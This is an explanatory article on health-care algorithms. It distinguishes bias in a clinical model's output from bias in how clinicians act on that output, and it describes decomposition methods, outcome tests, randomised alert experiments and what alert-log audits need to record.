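# Bias in how clinicians act on algorithm outputs, as distinct from bias in the algorithm

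## Bias in a prediction and bias in the response to it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals and clinics use it to warn staff that an inpatient is deteriorating, select people for lung cancer screening, advise on heart drugs, and choose patients for extra nursing support. Much of this software uses statistical models built from the records of past patients. Because those records reflect unequal care, researchers have worried since the 2010s that the models would reproduce it.

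A model's output is biased when its scores, flags or recommendations are systematically worse or less favourable for one group of patients than their condition warrants. Clinicians then decide how to act on that output, and their response is biased if they act differently on the same output for patients of different groups without a clinical reason. Bias in the response can produce unequal care even when the model is sound, and testing the model alone will not reveal it.

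### From patient data to treatment

*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical system that monitors a hospital's inpatients and warns a rapid response team about those likely to need intensive care within six hours. Its developers take features and a label from each old patient record. Features are the facts available when the prediction has to be made (pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results, age). The label is the outcome the model should predict, in this case whether the patient deteriorated. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The developers don't write a rule for which pulse rate is dangerous. The model derives the rule from the records, so it also picks up any distortions in them.

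The model converts a new patient's features into a score, often an estimated probability. A score is well calibrated when it agrees with what later happens. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a predicted 15% risk of death within 30 days. If the score is well calibrated, about 15 of every 100 patients who receive it will die in that time.

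The hospital then chooses a threshold, and the software flags every patient whose score is above it. If there is enough of the treatment for everyone, the threshold should be the point at which the expected costs of acting equal the expected benefits, according to Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a review of seven widely debated algorithms. For one lung cancer model, the recommended threshold is a risk of 2%. If the treatment is scarce, the threshold also depends on capacity and may be much higher.

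Three numbers describe how well the flags work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inpatients will deteriorate, and the model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, is 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, is 40%. Its specificity, the share of stable patients it does not flag, is 780 out of 900, or 87%. Lowering the threshold flags more of the deteriorating patients but also produces more false alarms.

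In the usual technical sense, a model is fair if its errors are about equal across groups, but developers may equalise different measures, such as sensitivity or positive predictive value. Rajkomar and colleagues point out that these aims can conflict because, except in special cases, no model can give two groups equal predictive values and also equal sensitivity and specificity. Anyone who calls a model fair therefore needs to specify the measure.

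A nurse or physician then reads the alert next to the chart, examines the patient, perhaps asks a colleague, and either acts on the alert or overrides it, which means dismissing it or departing from its recommendation. Treatment depends on that decision. Everything before the clinician sees the alert is part of the output. That includes the threshold, even though a hospital committee may well have chosen it, because it determines which patients are flagged before any clinician can respond.

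### The same gap from two causes

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B, have equal need for a treatment. The table shows two ways in which 160 patients in group A and 120 in group B could receive it.

| | Flagged, A | Flagged, B | Share acted on, A | Share acted on, B | Treated, A | Treated, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | 200 | 200 | 80% | 60% | 160 | 120 |
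| Case two | 200 | 150 | 80% | 80% | 160 | 120 |

In both cases, a hospital that counts only treatments will find 40 fewer patients treated in group B than in group A, but it won't be able to tell why. In case two, the model flags too few people in group B. If its developers correct it so that it flags 200, clinicians who act on 80% of the flags will treat 160, and the gap will close. In case one, the model already flags 200 patients in each group and needs no correction, because the gap arises afterward, in how clinicians respond to the alerts.

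In case one, an engineer could still make the totals match by lowering the threshold for group B until the model flagged 267 patients. Clinicians acting on 60% of those flags would treat 160. This is a poor fix because the additional 67 patients come from below the old threshold, so some of them would be treated while higher-risk patients whose flags clinicians had passed over would not. The flags for group B would also include more false alarms, which would give clinicians some reason to take them less seriously. Rajkomar and colleagues predict this last effect when a hospital lowers the threshold for only one group, and call it class-specific alert fatigue.

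The example depends on two assumptions that real hospitals can rarely take for granted. One is that the groups have equal need. If they don't, the difference between 200 flags and 150 does not prove bias. Coots and colleagues show this with people from a large lung screening trial. At the 2% threshold, the risk model selects 74% of Black participants, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants, mostly because the groups differ in their estimated risk. Screening every group at the White rate would mean screening Asian and Hispanic people with a risk as low as 1.2% and refusing Black people with a risk below about 2.6%, which would leave some people in all three groups worse off.

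The other assumption is that the flags are equally accurate for A and B. If flags in group B are more often false alarms, a clinician who gives them less weight is behaving reasonably. This is warranted discounting, which appears in the clinician's behaviour but is caused by the model. Clinicians may also have ordinary reasons for not acting, such as a patient declining treatment or a drug being unsafe with another condition. Case one is bias in the response only if neither unequal accuracy nor such reasons explain it, and counts of flags and treatments alone can't establish that.

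The two biases can occur together. If the algorithm flagged 150 patients in group B and clinicians acted on 60% of those flags, only 90 patients would receive treatment. The biases can also offset each other. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians might compensate for a model's weakness by watching a group more closely because they know the model performs poorly for it.

### When spending stands in for need

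The standard example of bias in the output comes from Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied a commercial model that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", programs that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely examine these products, but the researchers had the model's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict, and the patients' later health records. The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

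The model uses a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year. It predicted cost well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the score understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile, where the software automatically put patients forward for the program, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions (4.8 versus 3.8). Their diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia were also worse.

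Both findings hold because spending relates to sickness differently in Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations: transport, work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending accurately will rate a Black patient as less needy than an equally sick White patient.

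To measure the effect of the bias, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own national data, and Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that a label combining cost with health cut the bias by 86% on one measure. This is an example of case two on a very large scale, because the fault lay in the output and a change to the model removed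 most of it.

A less-cited part of the same study examines how doctors responded to the score. The software referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them. The final list of participants therefore reflected doctors' judgments as well as administrative rules, and it was 19.2% Black. The list would have been 18.3% Black if the program had drawn patients at random from within each percentile of the score, at the rate it actually enrolled people there. The study concludes that doctors redressed a small part of the algorithm's bias, but the difference between the two figures is well within chance (P = 0.83). On this evidence, doctors responded to a given score in much the same way for Black and White patients.

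Clinicians who respond to a biased score in the same way for every patient pass on almost all of its bias. Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score, so doctors had a clinical reason to enrol them more often. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile would have produced a list that was 26.9% Black.

### How the published classifications divide the field

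The idea that something can go wrong after a model produces its output is older than the Obermeyer study. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) complained that public debate had grouped many different problems under one name. They define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. The same model can then be biased by one standard and not by another, as was later shown for the cost model, which was biased about health but not about spending.

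Danks and London list five sources of algorithmic bias. A model may learn from unrepresentative training data. It may use information it should not, or omit information that would help. The calculation itself may be biased, sometimes for good technical reasons. People may use the model in a setting it was not designed for, as when a rural clinic uses a tool from a research hospital. The fifth source is interpretation bias, a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs. Their example is a surveillance system that ranks people by "surveillance value". That number might measure uncertainty about who someone is, the chance that the person is currently doing something wrong, or their resemblance to past offenders, and a user who misreads it will watch the wrong people.

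If a hospital treats a forecast of cost as a measure of need, Danks and London would locate the problem in how the score is used. Rajkomar and colleagues would locate it in the score's design, as a case of what they call label bias, where the label is an imperfect proxy that does not mean the same thing for all patients. Both descriptions are accurate. The first suggests telling users what the score means, and the second suggests predicting something other than cost.

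Interpretation bias overlaps only partly with bias in the response. A doctor who misreads every patient's score in the same way shows interpretation bias but treats the groups alike. Bias in the response can also occur without interpretation bias, as when a doctor understands the score perfectly but acts on it less often for group B.

Rajkomar and colleagues' glossary separates biases in model design and training data from biases in interactions with clinicians and with patients. Two of its terms for clinicians are still in use. Automation bias generally means relying on a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong, but the glossary limits it to clinicians who trust a model too much because they do not know that it is less accurate for a particular group. Dismissal bias occurs when clinicians become desensitised to alerts that are systematically wrong for a group. In the intensive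 care example, a model with lower sensitivity for African American patients would harm them through automation bias, since staff would assume that patients without an alert were safe. A lower positive predictive value would harm them through dismissal bias, since staff would learn to ignore their alerts.

Both definitions start with a model that performs worse for one group, so neither covers case one, where the flags are equally good but clinicians act on them unequally. The article briefly describes this situation without naming it. In its hypothetical example, a model calls out the cardiac catheterisation team for patients with chest pain, and the threshold is lowered for African American women because doctors had historically sent too few of them for the procedure. The article warns that this correction might fail if clinicians dismiss the predictions because of the same underlying bias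 against recommending the procedure for women.

The glossary also lists feedback loops and "allocation discrepancy" under its heading for clinicians. In a feedback loop, a model learns from decisions that its own predictions prompted. Allocation discrepancy means that a group receives fewer positive predictions and therefore fewer of the resources that follow from them. This is case two, a property of the output, so it seems somewhat out of place in a list of interactions between clinicians and models.

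Later authors have blurred the terms further. Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review by Japanese radiologists, adopt the scheme of Rajkomar and colleagues but use the term "rejection bias" and define it as desensitisation to excessive alerts in general, which leaves out the patient's group. They also define allocation discrepancy by low positive predictive values, whereas the original defines it by fewer positive predictions. These are different faults, because a group can receive many flags that are mostly wrong or very few that are nearly all correct.

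Other writers discuss clinicians' bias as something a model picks up from historical data. Levins (2019), in *Recognizing and Addressing Bias in Health Care AI/Algorithms*, summarises a viewpoint article by Ravi Parikh, Stephanie Teeple and Amol Navathe of the University of Pennsylvania. They are concerned about data that reflect "biased data generation or clinical practices", which a model then carries forward. In their account, social bias among clinicians is a source of statistical error in the output. They also suggest using software to check doctors' decisions, for instance by flagging a questionable opioid prescription at the end of a long day. But a doctor may override such a flag as well, and may do so more readily for some patients.

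Parikh and Navathe also co-wrote the 2025 review by Coots and colleagues, which sorts objections to health care algorithms into four types: whether the model uses race, whether its recommendations differ in frequency between groups, whether its error rates differ, and whether its label is biased. All four concern the output. Coots and colleagues argue that designers should judge an algorithm by its effects on people's lives rather than by statistical parity, which is a good reason to look at clinicians' responses too. But when they calculate the benefit of a diabetes screening model, they count the model's recommendations as if they were the decisions, which leaves clinicians out of the calculation.

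### Whether "algorithmic bias" is the right name

Published definitions of algorithmic bias differ on whether it includes a user's behaviour. Panch and colleagues, as quoted in *Barriers to and Facilitators of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Health Care*, say it occurs when "the application of an algorithm compounds existing inequities". Clinicians apply the algorithm, so case one qualifies. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* is similarly broad and includes any stage from data collection to implementation. *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World*, an ethical analysis of eye screening for diabetes in Singapore, defines bias more narrowly, as predictions or outputs that would unfairly help or harm a group if put into practice under prevailing conditions. That definition focuses on the output, although "prevailing conditions" could be stretched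 to include the habits of the clinicians who receive it. Another review, *Artificial intelligence for symptom assessment and patient-reported outcomes in neuro-oncology*, uses a separate term, "model deployment bias", for users' uncritical deference to a model's output.

There is a reasonable case for using "algorithmic bias" broadly, because patients are affected by the software and the clinician together, and someone who inspects only the software can approve a system that treats patients unequally. Danks and London argue for considering the whole system, including the human or machine that uses the output. They point out that a user can correct for a biased algorithm by not acting on its output alone. But they concede that applying a model in the wrong setting is "arguably user bias, not algorithmic bias", and they acknowledge that some would call interpretation bias simply user error.

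Their hesitation is justified, and for case one the label is misleading. Because of it, the hospital will go to the developer, who will find 200 flags in each group and nothing to fix. The label also implies that the problem depends on the algorithm, when the same clinicians might respond just as unequally to a paper guideline or a colleague's advice, and doctors referred too few African American women for catheterisation long before they had models to consult.

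The label fits dismissal bias better, because a defect in the model leads clinicians to ignore its alerts, but it is still incomplete. After the developers reduce the false alarms for group B, clinicians who spent a year learning to ignore those alerts may continue to do so. Ignoring them was a reasonable reaction to poor output, but it would now be a bias in the response.

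## How to tell which of the two caused an unequal outcome

When one group of patients receives less treatment than another, a hospital can divide the gap into a part that comes from the model's output and a part that comes from clinicians' responses. To do this, it needs to know how many patients in each group received each score and how many of those patients clinicians treated. These counts alone don't show whether either part is unfair.

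### Splitting the gap

Let pA(s) be the share of group A's patients who receive score s, and rA(s) the share of those patients whom clinicians treat. Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole group that has this score and receives treatment. Adding up the products for every score gives the group's treatment rate:

Treatment rate in A = sum over all s of pA(s) × rA(s)

The same formula with pB and rB gives the rate in group B. At any one score, simple algebra turns the difference between the two products into two terms:

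pA × rA − pB × rB = (pA − pB) × (rA + rB)/2 + (rA − rB) × (pA + pB)/2

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pA × rB and pB × rA twice each, with opposite signs, so they cancel and leave the left-hand side. The term containing pA − pB is the contribution of the output, which is the difference in how many patients get the score multiplied by the average response. The term containing rA − rB is the contribution of the response. Summing each term over all the scores splits the whole gap into these two contributions.

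In the earlier example of groups A and B, each gap had a single cause. Suppose instead that the model flags 200 of 1,000 patients in group A and 150 of 1,000 in group B. Clinicians act on 80% of the flags in A and 60% in B, and nobody without a flag receives treatment. Clinicians then treat 160 patients in A and 90 in B, a gap of 70. The difference of 50 flags, multiplied by the average response rate of 70%, accounts for 35 of those patients. The difference of 20 percentage points in response rate, multiplied by the average of 175 flags, accounts for the other 35.

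The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 to compare death rates in populations with different age structures. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published versions that used regression to study wages, and many researchers now call the method the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two approaches are identical only when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is ordinary linear regression. Flags and treatment decisions meet the first two conditions. Kitagawa's version needs only rates, so a hospital could give an outside investigator a table of counts without releasing any patient's record. If the score is a probability rather than a flag, the investigator can sort it into bands or use regression.

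### The choice of reference group

The even split of 35 and 35 comes from using averages. An investigator who instead took one group's response rate as the standard would get a different split.

| Response rate used to value the extra flags | Due to flags | Due to responses |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's, 80% | 40 | 30 |
| Group B's, 60% | 30 | 40 |
| The average, 70% | 35 | 35 |

These figures correspond to fixing the two problems in different orders. If the model is corrected first, so that it flags 200 patients in group B, clinicians acting on 60% of the flags will treat 120, and the gap will shrink by 30. Getting clinicians to respond equally will then close the remaining 40. If the hospital starts with the clinicians, the gap shrinks by 30, and correcting the model then closes the remaining 40. Either repair alone closes only 30, because ten of the missing treatments require both. Kitagawa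 also described a three-part version, which would divide the gap into 30 for the model, 30 for the clinicians and 10 for the interaction between them.

The choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of an intensive care dataset. With linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets, though the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two. With TabPFN, a pretrained transformer model, the sign changed in 76 subsets, and the reversal was significant in 19. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference, differences in condition at admission explained 2.1 points of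 that gap. With men as the reference, the same differences appeared to favour men by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers also prove that such reversals can occur with unlimited data and a correctly specified model.

A reversal could easily arise with alerts if clinicians favour one group at high scores and the other at moderate scores. In this hypothetical example the model flags 200 patients in each group:

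| | High score, A | High score, B | Moderate score, A | Moderate score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Share acted on | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Clinicians treat 140 patients in group A and 120 in group B. Responses add 20 patients to the gap if the investigator weights the differences in response by A's mix of scores, but reduce it by 20 if the investigator uses B's mix. The average is zero, so a hospital that reported only the average would conclude that clinicians respond evenly, even though they respond unequally at both score levels. Quintero and colleagues therefore object to averaging and recommend publishing the results for both reference groups. A table of response rates at each score would show the pattern directly.

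### What happens to responses when the model changes

The split describes a gap but doesn't predict how a fix would change it. According to *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023), the usual regression-based decompositions are not designed to answer causal questions. In the example above, the estimate that correcting the flags would add 30 of the 70 missing treatments assumes that clinicians would still act on 60% of group B's flags. They might not, because a different model would give them different information.

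*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) analyses this problem mathematically. Its decision-maker starts with an exaggerated belief about the difference between two groups, sees a prediction, and updates the belief in the statistically correct way. Suppose a clinician believes that patients with a certain presentation have a 35% risk if they belong to group A and 25% if they belong to group B, when the true risks are 31% and 29%. A model that ignores group membership predicts 30% for everyone. This matches the clinician's average and contains no information about the difference, so the clinician still assumes 35% and 25%. A model that uses group membership predicts 31% and 29%. A clinician who weighs the prediction and the earlier belief equally then assumes 33% and 27%, which narrows the gap from ten points to six.

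Leaving out group membership would remove the gap if software made the decisions alone, but it preserves the gap when a biased person makes them. In that case, including group membership makes the decisions more equal and, given enough data, more accurate. This result depends on the person being willing to learn, and it may fail for someone whose belief no data could change.

They also asked 1,241 online participants to predict people's scores on a mathematics test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, and the average score of similar people. When that average pooled men and women, participants predicted lower scores for women, although women had done better. When it was specific to gender, the difference in predicted scores was indistinguishable from zero. This fits the model, but the preliminary analysis suggests a less direct cause than a low opinion of women.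 Fewer of the women had degrees, and participants misjudged how education and age related to women's scores. For men and women of similar age and education, participants who saw the pooled average predicted similar scores, while those who saw the gender-specific average predicted higher scores for women. The experiment did not test whether clinicians would behave the same way with patients.

Care can also be unequal when treatment rates are equal. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* describes a case in which two groups receive a treatment equally often and would benefit equally on average, but in one group the treatment goes to the people who will benefit most, while in the other it goes to people at random. The second group ends up worse off, yet there is no gap in treatment rates to decompose.

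### When an unequal response is justified

Suppose a model flags 200 patients in each group, and treatment is worthwhile for anyone whose chance of needing it is above 40%. The flag's positive predictive value is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. A clinician who knows this and has no other information should treat the flagged patients in A but not those in B. The decomposition would attribute the entire gap of 200 treatments to the clinician's response, but that response is warranted discounting, because the clinician applied the same 40% threshold to everyone. Even so, 60 flagged patients in group B needed treatment and didn't get it. The remedy is a more accurate model, or a further test that can identify those 60.

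The discount has to match the difference in accuracy. If the predictive values were 50% and 45%, both would exceed the 40% threshold, and ignoring group B's flags would be a mistake even though they were somewhat less reliable. The clinician also needs evidence of the difference. An unfounded belief that a model performs badly for a group would produce the same entries in the hospital's records as a well-founded one.

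Clinicians can have good reason to respond differently to the same result in two groups, even if the model is fair in the sense of having equal sensitivity and specificity in both. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, give the example of a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in each group. In a group where 20% of people have the outcome, half of those who test positive have it. In a group where 30% have the outcome, the figure is about 63%. If treatment were worthwhile only above 60%, a clinician would be justified in treating patients who test positive in the second group but not in the first. When a score is well calibrated in both groups, the same score means the same risk, so this justification disappears. Investigators should therefore compare predicted with observed risk in each group before interpreting any difference in response.

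Correcting even a badly calibrated algorithm may change few treatment decisions. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) examined a diabetes risk model that was badly miscalibrated because it ignored race. Adding race left the screening recommendation unchanged for 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black people, because it changed recommendations only for people close to the threshold. The average benefit of adding race was worth about $7.77 per Asian person, $1.60 per White person, and almost nothing per Hispanic or Black person. Similar miscalibration could explain why clinicians respond unequally to borderline scores, but it would be a weak explanation for a large treatment gap among patients far above the threshold.

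Economists distinguish statistical discrimination, where a decision-maker uses group membership only because it helps predict something relevant, from taste-based discrimination, where the decision-maker prefers one group. The Computing Community Consortium points out in *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) that better information about individuals may reduce or remove statistical discrimination. Warranted discounting is a form of statistical discrimination, so a hospital can test for it by giving clinicians a more accurate score and seeing whether the gap narrows.

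Clinicians also have information that isn't in the model's inputs. A nurse can see that a patient looks much better than an hour ago, and a doctor may know that a recommended drug made the patient ill last year. If such facts are more common in one group of patients, clinicians can respond differently to that group without being biased. An investigator who lacks these facts faces omitted-variable bias, an error caused by failing to adjust for something that influenced the decision. But the possibility of unrecorded facts doesn't show that a gap is free of bias. To investigate further, the investigator could ask clinicians for their reasons at the time, or have reviewers read a sample of charts with the patient's group concealed.

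Adjusting for more variables can hide inequality, because some of them may result from unequal care. If doctors refer fewer patients in group B to specialists, an analysis that compares only patients with the same referral history will remove part of the inequality it is meant to find. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) proposes that researchers state which variables are "allowable", meaning acceptable reasons for a difference. It shows that common versions of the Oaxaca-Blinder method make this choice implicitly. One version treats no variable as an allowable reason for unequal treatment, and another treats all of them as allowable. The choice of variables and their form can change the result greatly. In *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a British study, measured characteristics explained 85% of the gap in mental health scores between ethnic minority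 women and the rest of the population in the main analysis, but 38% in one alternative and 86% in another.

Patients' decisions can also cause unequal treatment rates. Suppose clinicians offer treatment to 160 of 200 flagged patients in each group, everyone in group A accepts, and 40 people in group B decline. The hospital will record 160 treatments in group A and 120 in group B, the same totals it could record if clinicians had responded unequally to the flags. Paulus and Kent note that in shared decision-making the patient may be the one who decides, and a hospital that overrode refusals to equalise its totals would not help anyone. But a refusal can depend on how the clinician explained the treatment and how long the conversation took. Recording offers separately from acceptances shows where the gap arose, and interviews with patients can help explain it.

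### Checking whether treated patients needed treatment

An investigator who doesn't know everything the clinicians knew can look at the results of their decisions. The economist Gary Becker proposed this approach, now called the outcome test, for studying discrimination in areas such as lending. If banks demand more of Black applicants, the Black applicants who get loans should repay them more often than white borrowers do. In medicine, investigators compare how often treated patients in each group turn out to have needed treatment. A higher proportion in group B suggests that clinicians treated B's patients only when the case was especially strong.

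The outcome test can fail because it uses an average over all treated patients, whereas a double standard affects the patients near the treatment threshold. Suppose clinicians treat everyone with a risk above 40%. Half of the treated patients in group A have a risk of 50% and half have a risk of 90%, an average of 70%. In group B, half have a risk of 50% and half 60%, an average of 55%. Someone using the test would conclude that clinicians held group A to a higher standard, although the threshold was the same for both groups. If clinicians then raised the threshold for group B to 55%, they would treat only its patients at 60%. B's average would still be lower than A's, so someone using the test would still conclude that clinicians discriminated against A, even though they would be treating A's patients at 50% and turning away B's.

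Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that it can mislead investigators in practice as well as in theory. They developed a threshold test, which simultaneously estimates each group's distribution of risk and the threshold applied to that group. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) notes that the answer depends partly on the model's structure and the analyst's prior assumptions, not only on the data.

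*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes a simpler remedy, combining the outcome test with a comparison of decision rates. An investigator would conclude that clinicians set a higher bar for group B only if they treated B's patients less often than other patients, and if treated patients in B needed treatment more often than treated patients outside B. Together, the two findings are conclusive if the share of patients at each risk level who belong to group B either keeps rising or keeps falling as risk rises.

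The proof is short if clinicians treat everyone whose risk is above a bar, which may differ by group. Under the condition, one group's risks are higher overall. Suppose the bar for B is no higher than the bar for A. If B has the higher risks, at least as large a share of its patients will clear the bar, so its treatment rate can't be lower. If A has the higher risks, its treated patients will need treatment at least as often as B's. Group B therefore can't have both a lower treatment rate and a higher rate of need among treated patients unless its bar is higher. If the group with the lower treatment rate also has the lower rate of need, the investigator can't draw a conclusion, so the method will miss some real discrimination.

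The condition fails when risk is much easier to judge in one group. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group, 38% of applicants get loans and 67% of those borrowers repay, while in the other, 50% get loans and 62% repay. The combined test wrongly indicates discrimination against the first group, whose risk is easier to judge. The condition held approximately in their data on lending, law students, criminal defendants and police searches, but none of those data came from medicine. A hospital investigating a model that is known to work better for one group has particular reason to doubt that the condition holds.

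The outcome test suits decisions about diagnostic testing, because a scan or biopsy shows whether the patient had the disease. Treatment decisions are harder to test this way, since treatment changes the outcome that the investigator wants to observe. If a patient receives intensive care and recovers, nobody can be sure whether the patient would have deteriorated without it.

### Withholding the output at random

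Response rates among flagged patients count those whom clinicians would have treated anyway. Suppose that without an alert, clinicians would treat 70% of the high-risk patients in group A and 40% of those in group B, and that with the alert they treat 80% and 60%. They respond unequally to the same output, but the alert has reduced the gap from 30 percentage points to 20. A hospital that looked only at responses to alerts might switch off software that was helping group B. To measure the alert's effect, it needs data on comparable patients whose clinicians did not see an alert.

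*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports such an experiment in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff calculated risk scores for every arrested person but gave them to the judge only when the case number was even. The judge then decided whether to require cash bail. In the first 1,891 cases, showing the scores had little overall effect. The results suggested that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, widening an existing gap between the sexes, while racial differences hardly changed. The scores did not use gender, so inspecting their inputs would not have revealed this effect.

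The researchers judged fairness by a criterion from *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), which compares people whom the decision would affect in the same way. Applied to medicine, it would mean checking whether patients who would deteriorate without treatment and recover with it are equally likely to get it in both groups. This is close to what most people mean by equal care, but investigators can never observe both outcomes for one patient. They have to estimate how many patients of each type there are, using assumptions about what the decision-maker knew. The Wisconsin judge also had a police officer's account of each arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, so the researchers tested how far their results depended on such unrecorded information.

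Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that the same design can answer a narrower question, how alerts change the number of mistakes clinicians make, with fewer assumptions. A hospital can see when a clinician leaves a patient untreated who then deteriorates, but not when a clinician treats a patient who would have been fine without treatment. Randomisation makes the total number of patients who would have been fine without treatment about the same with and without alerts. If the alert group has ten more untreated patients who stay well, it must have about ten fewer unnecessary treatments. The hospital can therefore calculate the change in mistakes for each group of patients, even though it can't count all the mistakes. The calculation assumes that alerts affect outcomes only through the treatment decision, which would be false if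 an alert also led nurses to check on a patient more often.

In the Wisconsin data, the judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75% after seeing it, but the rate of mistaken decisions did not change significantly. Measuring only agreement would have made the recommendations look modestly successful.

A hospital that can't withhold alerts can compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. CCC recommends this method, called regression discontinuity, when randomisation is not possible. If the threshold is 40, a patient with a score of 41 is probably much like one with a score of 39, so a sudden jump in treatment at 40 is likely to be an effect of the alert. A larger jump for group A than for group B would indicate that borderline alerts influence clinicians more when the patient is in group A. The method gives no information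 about patients with much higher scores.

### What an audit of alert logs needs

Most hospitals will have to rely on their existing logs. If those logs contain only alerts and clicks, hospitals can use them to check whether override rates differ, but not to make the comparisons described above.

| What to record | What it allows the auditor to check |
|---|---|
| Scores for all patients, including those without an alert | Whether the output differs between groups |
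| The alert type, threshold and software version | Whether patients received the same output |
| The clinician's click, stated reason and later orders | Whether the clinician acted on the alert |
| Offers of treatment and refusals | Whether the gap arose from patients' choices |
| Outcomes | Whether the flags were equally accurate |
| The clinician, unit, time and workload | Whether the circumstances were similar |

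How a clinician clicks on an alert does not reliably show what care they gave. *Design Principles Developed through User-Centered and Socio-Technical Methods Improve Clinician Satisfaction* (2020) tested alerts about how patients' genes affect their response to drugs. With the original designs, clinicians did not always take the clinical action that matched their click. An auditor needs to check the orders as well as the clicks, because a doctor may dismiss an alert and then follow its advice, or accept it and do nothing.

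Override rates should also be compared within the same alert. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites reviews in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the system. If patients in group B take more drugs that trigger a warning known to be unhelpful, their overall override rate will be higher even if clinicians treat each warning the same way for both groups. Clinicians also ignore more alerts when they are busy or have seen them repeatedly, so a group that tends to arrive during busy shifts may receive less attention for that reason.

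Each of these subdivisions leaves fewer patients to compare. Suppose clinicians act on 80% of 200 flags in group A and 75% of 200 flags in group B. The 95% confidence interval for the five-point gap runs from about −3 to 13 points, which is compatible with no difference or a large one. With 2,000 flags in each group, it would run from about 2 to 8 points. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, warns that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no disparity or that the smallest subgroup is too small to reveal one. An audit that reports no significant difference should state how large a difference it could have missed.

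Comparing how each clinician responds to patients in the two groups removes differences in personal habits, but it can also hide the inequality. Suppose one doctor receives 180 flags for patients in group A and 20 for patients in group B, and acts on 80% of both. Another receives 20 flags for A and 180 for B, and acts on 40% of both. Neither doctor treats the groups differently, but together they act on 76% of the flags in group A (152 of 200) and 44% of those in group B (88 of 200).

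An audit that compared the two groups only within each clinician's patients would find no gap. The auditor can avoid missing it by decomposing the gap by clinician instead of by score, which attributes all 64 missing treatments to which doctor the patients saw. Training the doctors to treat the two groups alike would not help, because each already does. The hospital should instead find out why the second doctor acts on so few alerts, and whether that doctor has too many patients.

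## Implicit bias among clinicians and whether it predicts their decisions

Implicit bias is one possible cause of clinicians responding unequally to the same information about different patients. It is an automatic association with a social group that can affect a person's judgment without their intending it. Researchers usually measure it with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which uses reaction times in a sorting task to estimate the strength of such associations.

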